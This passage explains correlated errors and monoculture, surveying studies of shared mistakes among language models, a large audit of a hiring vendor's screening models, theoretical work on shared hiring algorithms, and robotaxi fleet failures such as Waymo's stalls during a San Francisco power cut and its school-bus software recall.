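Failures that look different can also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying error. The models were mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the failure rates are probably out of date. Newer models may not share fewer mistakes, even if they fail less often. The agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment failed less often than the students and still failed together.

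### Many models from one dataset

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with only one dataset can still train several accurate models that rarely all make a mistake about the same person. Suppose someone applies to five banks for a loan, and each bank's model has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If each model learned from separate data, the chance of all five rejecting her would be 1 in 100,000. Cohen and colleagues want a similar guarantee from one dataset, with the chance of a unanimous mistake shrinking exponentially as the number of models grows.

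Whether this is possible depends on where the mistakes come from. Suppose the applicant belongs to a qualified group that makes up one in 1,000 people. A random dataset of 1,000 people contains nobody from that group about 37% of the time, and then every model trained on it may reject her, however many models there are. Lowering that chance to 1% takes a dataset of about 4,600 people, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 13,800. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to lower the chance of a unanimous mistake to γ grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ).

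Other mistakes come from random choices made during training, and retraining on the same data can help with these. The proof requires pointwise replicability, which means that if the random choices stay fixed, two different datasets usually lead to the same prediction about a given person. Let s be the chance that the two predictions differ, and let q be the chance that a single model is wrong about that person, where q is below one half. Then, for at least a fraction 1 − √s of datasets, k models trained on the same data are all wrong with probability at most (2q + √s)^k. If q is 5% and s is 1%, five models are all wrong at most 0.032% of the time for at least nine in ten datasets.

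If the choice of dataset hardly affects the prediction, the random choices made during training must largely decide it. Each training run makes new random choices, so predictions can vary between runs.

The data required for replicability grow roughly with 1/s² or faster. Collecting k times as much data and giving each model its own share usually requires less data than replicability does, and Cohen and colleagues recommend it unless the developer wants replicability for other reasons. The models' mistakes are then independent for each given person, just as Eckhardt and Lee's programmers were independent for each given input, but they are not independent across the whole population, because some people are still harder to judge than others.

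If the developer cannot collect more data, training two separate models means splitting what there is, and each will generally be less accurate than one model that learns from all of it. But the two may both be wrong about the same person less often than the single model is wrong. Cohen and colleagues show this for the case where some rule of the permitted kind fits the data perfectly. The chance that both models err on a random case is at most proportional to d/n, where n is the number of examples and d measures how complex the permitted rules are. On the hardest problems, one model trained on all the data can err more often than that by a factor of about log(n/d). An applicant who needs only one approval might therefore prefer the banks to split the data, although each bank would get a more accurate model by using all of it.

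## How often language models make the same mistakes

Companies train their language models on large, overlapping parts of the public internet. People who ask a second model to check the first, or who use several models in case one fails, are relying on the models to make different mistakes despite this overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards. HELM, run at Stanford University, had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face had 349 models' answers to 12,032 harder ones. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

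The leaderboard comparisons included only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions by being right. On HELM, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks. On the résumé task, the differences between the models' ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies.

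A third is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three-quarters of the models that err choose one wrong option and an eighth choose each of the other two, pairs of them will match 59% of the time even if they choose independently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was tempting.

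The 60% figure also cannot be used in the formula for the effective number, because it is not a correlation. Two models that rarely err on the same question could still give the same wrong answer whenever they do.

With the other recorded features held equal, models from the same company matched more often than models from different companies, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing an architecture, the basic design of the network, added 8 points on Hugging Face. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched more often than two average ones, by about 14 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face, even if different companies had built them. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

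Part of the accuracy effect may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong for the same response, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's recorded errors than of a less accurate one's.

### Newer models

The best models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in each of 400 pairs. The three were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they count as 1.4 independent judges. Five small models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

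It would be easy to conclude that better models are more dangerous together. But the chance that two models both fail also depends on how often each fails, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) set out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

Chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' failure rates, and the first term is the rate at which both would fail if their failures were independent. Two of the newer models, each wrong 8% of the time, are both wrong about 5% of the time. Two of the small models, each wrong 34% of the time, are both wrong about 16% of the time. The newer pair fails together much less often, even though its failures are more correlated. But when one of the newer models errs, the other also errs about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the small models, so a second model is less useful as a check on the first.

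Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the average correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

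One apparent exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored models on 62 tasks. The scores of eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of the two best, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. This result comes from one pair of models on 62 tasks, so it does not outweigh the larger studies, but it suggests that strong models need not converge.

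Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. Chen attributes the gap to some problems causing every model to fail at once, much like the rare flaw that stopped all 100,000 machines in the earlier example. On Kohli's sentence pairs, all nine judges were wrong 51 times in 1,000, compared with less than once expected if their errors were independent.

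The test format also matters, because multiple-choice tests can make it look as though some model always knows the answer. Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions in two ways. When the questions were multiple choice, each was answered correctly by at least one model, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on the same ten questions. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model usually guesses correctly. If 50 models picked at random from four options, they would all be wrong less than once in a million questions.

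### Ten copies in a prediction market

Copies of one model are the extreme case. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model from Meta, trade in a simulated prediction market. Traders in such a market buy shares that pay out if a given answer is right, and the price serves as the group's estimate of how likely that answer is. The two-option questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

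When copies of the same model answered separately, their errors had an average correlation of 0.68 across four small models, from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Between different models it was 0.40. For a group of ten, the effective numbers are:

Ten copies of one model: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4

Ten models correlated at 0.40: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.40) = 2.2

The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, and a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. The margins of error (5.2 and 1.7 points) overlap, so the market may not have been worse, but it was clearly not much better. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies did about as well. Adding copies makes it clearer which answer the model tends to give, but that doesn't help on questions where that answer is wrong.

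Copies of the same model can give different answers because language models choose their words partly at random. Raising the randomness from a low to a normal setting cut the correlation between copies from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy, but ten copies were still equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. Raising it further made the answers worse.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kind of answer raters prefer. In the open model Tulu 3, they found that the correlation between copies rose after this stage from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a related kind of training and found that the correlation among the resulting judges fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The two results are compatible because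 Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model, while Hossain and colleagues mostly compared different models. Training could make each model more consistent with itself without making it more like the others.

These results all come from small models answering questions designed to trick people, and none of the questions was about the future. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro give probabilities for 568 real yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all already settled. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro left out 154 questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The usual formula makes the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, slightly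 fewer than Spiro's own figure of about 1.3.

Some of that correlation would exist even between faultless forecasters. Two people who each give a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin are always wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so their errors have a correlation of 1, though neither has made a mistake. A correlation of 0.77 on forecasts of uncertain events is therefore weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it would be on a test of known facts. The models did make mistakes, however, as they all overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and their mean squared errors were about twice that of the Metaculus community.

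### Shared flaws and hard questions

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a more general version of this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Researchers often describe similar models as an algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms with shared parts. Jo and colleagues argue that anyone who says models agree too much must first decide how much agreement to expect.

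Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and every model gets them wrong 5% of the time, while the other half are hard and every model gets them wrong 55% of the time. On any given question, the models err independently. Each model is wrong 30% of the time overall, so someone who knew only that would expect two models to be both wrong on 9% of questions (0.3²). They are in fact both wrong on 15%:

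(0.05² + 0.55²) / 2 = 0.1525

The correlation between the models' errors is 0.30, which makes ten such models equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programmers, this correlation can arise simply because some tasks are harder than others.

Jo and colleagues reanalyzed Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers) with a baseline that accounts for question difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability score and each question two scores, one for difficulty and one for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They assumed the models were otherwise independent and counted only agreement beyond what these scores predict as excess. On HELM, most of the excess disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected. On Hugging Face, the excess shrank but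 did not disappear.

This does not show that the HELM models are independent, as Jo and colleagues point out. They estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a flaw shared by every model makes the questions it affects look hard. They also treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that every model tends to choose looks like a hard item too. Shared flaws are therefore hardest to detect when every model has them. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which are the most likely to resemble one another, they found almost no excess correlation until they added other companies' models. Similarly, 40 random forests that predicted people's incomes looked independent until the comparison included other kinds of model.

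A baseline can also account for too much of the agreement between models. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of agreement, some baseline explains all of it. Their proof gives each question a hidden property that lists which models will get it right. Knowing that property is enough to predict every result, so no correlation remains. They recommend choosing a baseline on theoretical grounds, justifying the choice of models and questions, checking whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines, and looking for the reason if it does not. When they did this for Hugging Face, they found two clusters that matched the models' developers better than the subjects the models were good at. They concluded that some monoculture exists there, but could not tell whether it does for HELM.

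Other studies that adjusted for difficulty got very different results. Kohli's measure of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed, explained little of the panel's shortfall. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how weaker models did, the correlation between leading models stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. These results don't contradict Jo and colleagues', because the questions that are hard for people, for weak models and for the tested models themselves differ.

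### Which baseline matters for adding up risks

Someone adding up risks can avoid much of this dispute, because the formulas for the risk floor and the effective number use the correlation over the cases that will actually come up, without adjusting for difficulty. If ten models check a medical scan that is hard to read, they may all miss the tumour, and the patient is no better off if they missed it because the scan was hard rather than because they share a flaw.

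Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both kinds of correlation in the same data. They asked 15 small and medium-sized models for rough estimates of 529 quantities, about 350 times each. On any one question, two copies' deviations from their model's average answer were practically uncorrelated. Across questions, the correlation between copies' errors was 0.91, because the average answer was far off, and in a different way for each question. Thirty copies were thus equivalent to 1.1 independent ones, and averaging their estimates typically cut the error by only 1.7%. If the estimates had centred on the true answer to each question, averaging would have cut the error by more than 70%. Letting the copies debate removed 93% of their disagreement but almost none of the shared error. Between different models, the correlation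 across questions was 0.59, so thirty different models would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones.

The baseline matters for deciding what to do about the risk. Asking a person will help if language models share a flaw that people lack, but if a question is hard for everyone, neither a person nor another company's model will help. Kohli gives an effective number of 2.2 for his nine models and 5.8 for human annotators on the same sentence pairs, which suggests that asking people would help there.

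### From test answers to harm

In all these studies, every model answers the same questions, whereas a thousand copies of a model in daily use mostly answer different ones. This difference greatly changes the risk in the example of easy and hard questions.

| A thousand answers, each with a 30% chance of failure | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 400 failures | Effective number |
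|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copies get the same question | 300 | 250 | 50% | 3.4 |
| Each copy gets its own question | 300 | 14 | practically 0% | 1,000 |
| Each copy gets its own question, but the failure rate in use is either 20% or 40% | 300 | 101 | 24% | 21 |

If all the copies get the same question, either about 50 or about 550 of them fail. If each copy gets its own question, drawn independently from the same mixture, easy and hard questions balance out and the aggregation argument works well, even though a test of the model would show the same correlation of 0.30 in both cases. The correlations in these studies therefore apply most directly to panels of models, models that check one another, and crowds of users who ask the same thing at once.

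The last row is the greater concern for a designer whose copies handle unrelated cases. In that row, the copies share an unknown failure rate, as in the box of biased coins, and the correlation is only about 0.05. Comparing models on a fixed set of questions can't measure this correlation, because it depends on how much the questions that come up in use differ from the test questions and on whether the hard ones arrive together.

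Models can also cause the same harm without giving the same answer. If two clinics' models recommend different wrong drugs, Kim and colleagues' measure counts a disagreement, but both patients get the wrong drug. Different wrong answers are less serious when a panel of models votes, as Joseph argued about N-version programming.

Wrong answers usually do harm only if someone acts on them. Spiro looked for signs that forecasters had absorbed language models' biases, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out.

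Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models were too confident that something would happen. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models learned their biases from people. Afterwards it was −0.28, but with only five topics and 60 later questions, the change could easily be due to chance. Metaculus forecasters are also, as Spiro notes, among the people least likely to copy a model's answer, because they are experienced and more accurate than the models Spiro tested.

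## One hiring vendor, many employers

Job applicants also rely on an aggregation argument. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of passing each employer's first screening and applies to ten employers. If the ten decisions are independent, her chance of being rejected by all ten is only 2.8% (0.7^10). But if all ten employers use the same score and the same pass mark, they all make the same decision, and her chance of ten rejections is 70%. She passes three screenings on average in both cases, because with a shared score she also has a 30% chance of passing all ten.

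Much weaker correlation matters too. If people's chances of acceptance vary smoothly around 30%, so that any two decisions about the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the chance of ten rejections is about 9%.

### Four million applications

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) called this pattern outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get the same result from many decision-makers, and linked it to shared algorithms and training data. Several of the same researchers have since tested the idea on real job applications in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), using records from the hiring vendor pymetrics for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 3.4 million applicants, who made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

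Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. Employers rarely look further at the rest, who make up 41.8% of applications on average.

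The 1,746 positions shared 555 models. The models all use the same record of how an applicant played, which pymetrics keeps for 330 days, so one bad session can count against someone for most of a year. Forty-two models served more than one company, so two employers could get an identical score for the same person, although few people applied to two companies that shared a model.

Bommasani and colleagues measured the share of people whom pymetrics recommended for none of the positions they applied to. They compared this with the share expected if each application had come from a different, randomly chosen person, with every position keeping its own rejection rate. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Both shares were higher than expected if rejections were independent.

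As a rough comparison, if each application had a 50% chance of rejection and the decisions were independent, about 6% of people who made four applications would have all of them rejected, as would one in 1,000 of those who made ten. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figures would be 3% and one in 6,000. Ten applications therefore gave about as much protection against total rejection as four or five independent ones.

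However, about 84% of applicants applied only once, and only 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure for ten applications represents about 21 people. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people.

It is harder to say how much of the correlation comes from the shared vendor. Good applicants would do well everywhere even if every employer judged them separately, and the independent baseline does not account for differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not distinguish good judgment from a shared mistake. The same difficulty arises when language models all fail on hard questions.

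They compared their results with an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, which did not all use one screening vendor. The rate of total rejection in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that would make real people's results correlate. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the vendor than it first appears.

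Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and got usable results for 939 of them. Each of the 939 passed at least 52 models. When the researchers limited each person to models that plausible fellow applicants had faced, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent. Passing only gets an application in front of a human recruiter, so getting an interview would usually take more applications.

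### What the pooled audit missed

Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US regulators use, a selection process deserves scrutiny if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Researchers from pymetrics had pooled all their applications and found no such gap. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the applications they studied. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

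The results were different for individual positions. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% fell below the threshold for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have passed.

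Pooling can hide such gaps because they partly cancel out. Suppose a vendor recommends 70% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 35% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group applies equally to both, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.95 for the pooled data but 0.70 for finance jobs.

Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and the games included no questions about it. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*) that the study contains "no causal evidence", but she guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. The findings may also not apply to vendors that screen résumés or videos. According to Lichtenberg (2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*), Harver, which owns pymetrics,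 did not respond to a request for comment.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that employers can all do worse by sharing an algorithm than by using their own judgment, even if the algorithm is more accurate and nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. A firm can use its own ranking, which is independent of its rival's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

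A small example shows how this can go wrong. There are two equally strong candidates and one weak one. A firm's own ranking puts the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. The algorithm never puts the weak candidate first, but puts them second half the time and last the other half.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses first always gets a strong candidate. The other firm gets the algorithm's second choice, who is strong only half the time. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so each has a 75% chance of a strong hire.

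If both firms use their own rankings, the firm that goes first gets a strong candidate 80% of the time. When it does, one strong and one weak candidate remain, and the second firm's ranking puts the strong one higher 65% of the time. When the first firm takes the weak candidate, the second is certain to get a strong one. The second firm's chance of getting a strong candidate is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 72%, and the average for the two firms is 76%.

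| Chance that a firm hires a strong candidate | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 76% | 72.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 90% | 75% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 75% instead of 76%. The algorithm is better at picking one person, but two independent rankings contain more information than one ranking used twice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two posts to fill. After choosing its favourite, the committee may do better to rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day than to take the runner-up from its first list.

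Their theorem has two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. A firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would do better in total using their own rankings.

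The loss may be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, it is about 4%. In another, with three firms, the average quality of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than the firms' own rankings, the loss disappears. With some kinds of ranking error, the conditions do not hold, and sharing an algorithm can be harmless or even helpful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in the hiring markets it models, monoculture does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare".

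### If the number of jobs is fixed

The applicant's calculation at the start assumed that her chance with each employer stays at 30% whether or not the employers share a score. That can be true of a first screening, but not of job offers if the number of jobs is fixed.

Suppose ten employers together have jobs for 30% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers share one score, the top 30% get jobs and the other 70% get none. If they use ten unrelated scores and each accepts its top 30%, about 97% of applicants get at least one offer, which is far more than the number of jobs. Each employer must therefore raise its cutoff until only about 3.5% of applicants pass, and 70% again get no job.

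Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model this with many firms and applicants who also have preferences about where they work. A shared algorithm changes who gets jobs, but not how many people do. When many firms evaluate applicants separately, they hire almost only the best ones, provided the firms' errors are independent and extreme errors are rare enough. This is because an applicant needs only one score above the bar, and a strong applicant's best score will nearly always be higher than a weak applicant's. If the firms share a score, a strong applicant who happens to get a low one has the same low score at every firm.

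But a shared score also helps some applicants. Anyone who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. On average, people who are hired like their jobs better than they would under separate evaluations. A shared score makes some applicants more likely to get their favourite job but less likely to get any job, so a risk-averse applicant might reasonably prefer separate evaluations. Extra applications don't help under a shared score, which removes an advantage from people who can send many.

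Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics exaggerate the problem of exclusion, because the number of jobs is fixed. With two jobs, three candidates and completely random rankings, each candidate goes without a job a third of the time, whether or not the firms share a ranking. They also doubt that real alternatives would be independent, since human recruiters share biases and separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data. A vendor could also average many separate evaluations into one score. In their simulations, the averaged score did better than separate evaluations, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. However, if every employer used the averaged score, a low score would still count against an applicant at all of them.

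### The same total, shared out differently

Hedden and Raghavan's argument is about jobs. At the screening stage, each employer can pass the same number of applications to a human and still leave very different numbers of people with nothing. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to ten employers and pass each screening 30% of the time:

| 1,000 people, ten applications each | Independent decisions | One score decides all ten |
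|---|---|---|
| Expected passes | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Standard deviation of the total | 46 | 145 |
| People who pass nowhere | 28 | 700 |
| People who pass everywhere | practically none | 300 |

Sharing a score makes little difference to the total number of passes. The total stays fairly predictable because the correlation is between decisions about the same person, and different people's results are still independent. The aggregation argument therefore works for society as a whole but not for an individual applicant, who cannot average her results with other people's.

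Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past a screening does little for someone who doesn't get the job. But the same people can also be rejected year after year. If 70% of people are jobless each year, then after five years 168 people in 1,000 will have been jobless throughout if the years are independent, and 700 if the same people are rejected every time. The number of jobless person-years is the same in both cases, but the second is probably much worse because long unemployment harms people's finances and health. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm would cause this, because a decent one would respond to new qualifications and recent work. They add that separate evaluations, if accurate, might also keep choosing the same people.

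### Choosing some people at random

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose using lotteries to break the pattern. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who argues that everyone with a claim to something scarce should get a chance at it, and that people with stronger claims should get better chances. Under their scheme, an employer draws one person at a time, and each remaining candidate's chance of being drawn is proportional to their score.

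A partial lottery can lower the correlation between employers' decisions. Suppose ten employers each interview 30 of the same 100 applicants, and all use the same score. If they all take the top 30, the other 70 people get no interviews. If each takes the top 20 and draws the other ten at random from the remaining 80, the correlation between two employers' decisions falls from 1 to 0.58, and only about 21 people get no interviews. This works only if the employers draw separately. If a vendor made one draw for all of them, 70 people would again get no interviews.

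The obvious objection to the lottery is that it turns away people with better scores. In this example, the applicants ranked 21 to 30 each got ten interviews without the lottery, and get 1.25 on average with it. Hedden and Raghavan argue that candidates with different merits do not have equal claims to a job, and that fairness may require giving it to the strongest. They add that even if everyone should have some chance, a lottery can be further from the ideal odds than a fixed choice. If two people should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% is closer than giving them 50% each.

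Jain and colleagues reply that scores are less certain than a strict cut-off implies. In a standard dataset used to predict whether people have high incomes, 95% of people have the same recorded characteristics as both some high earners and some low earners. When the score barely distinguishes the person ranked 30th from the person ranked 40th, the employer loses little by choosing between them by lottery. The employer loses more when the score is accurate, while most of the lottery's benefit goes to applicants.

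Like a lottery, the independent rankings in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model make employers' choices less alike, but they also add information about the candidates, which a random draw does not. So if an employer can afford a separate evaluation that is nearly as accurate as the vendor's, that seems the better way to reduce the correlation.

Still, a lottery can produce information later. An employer who never interviews applicants the algorithm scores low cannot find out which of them would have done well. Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. Hedden and Raghavan consider the failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated people choosing between two options of unknown quality, each taking whichever had done better so far. When everyone shared the same information, an unlucky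 early run could put them all off the better option, and they missed it more often than separate groups did.

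## Robotaxi fleets under a shared fault or a shared emergency

In hiring, a shared score leaves the total number of passes fairly predictable because different applicants' results are still independent. The total number of failures in a robotaxi fleet can vary much more, because one fault or emergency can affect hundreds of cars at once. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had both in late 2025.

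### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go and waits until someone answers.

Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities commission a timeline. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some of the stops were unrelated to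 dark signals.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is a count of stops, so it may include the same car more than once. The agency also reported that people had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

The dark signals alone do not explain this, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars also shared a queue for help from Waymo's remote assistants, who number about 70, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing. Suppose the assistants can answer 100 requests a minute. Hardly any car waits long at 90 requests a minute, but at 110 the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300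 cars are waiting and a new request takes three minutes to answer.

One car's request hardly affects another's until requests exceed the limit, after which each request delays all the later ones. The correlation between cars therefore depends on the size of the emergency. Waymo says its confirmation procedure worked in smaller outages, and records from those outages would have made the cars look nearly independent.

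Human drivers faced the same dark traffic signals and sat in the same gridlock, which became so bad that police directed traffic by hand. But each driver decided separately when to cross, without waiting for a call centre. Some had to swerve around stopped Waymos.

### The school-bus fault

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and stay stopped until it turns off its signals. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped and then drove on too early.

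Waymo explained the cause to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off.

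The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and every car received the repair between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed in December and covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, while Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

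These failures happened at different times because each one occurred only when a car encountered a school bus. As in the earlier example of cars that misjudge wet roads, the whole fleet had a higher failure rate, and local conditions determined which cars failed and when.

People also break this rule. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the repair. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and four ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo waited. The Waymo sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo passed too, followed by one more vehicle. The five other drivers used their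 own judgement, but their errors were probably not independent, since they all faced the same road layout and may have seen one another pass.

### Stoppages and recalls in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). The city had over 1,000 of these cars (Caixin Global, 2026), so up to a tenth of the local fleet may have stopped together. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

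Other stoppages began with street conditions. On 4 July, Waymos in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, as *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported.

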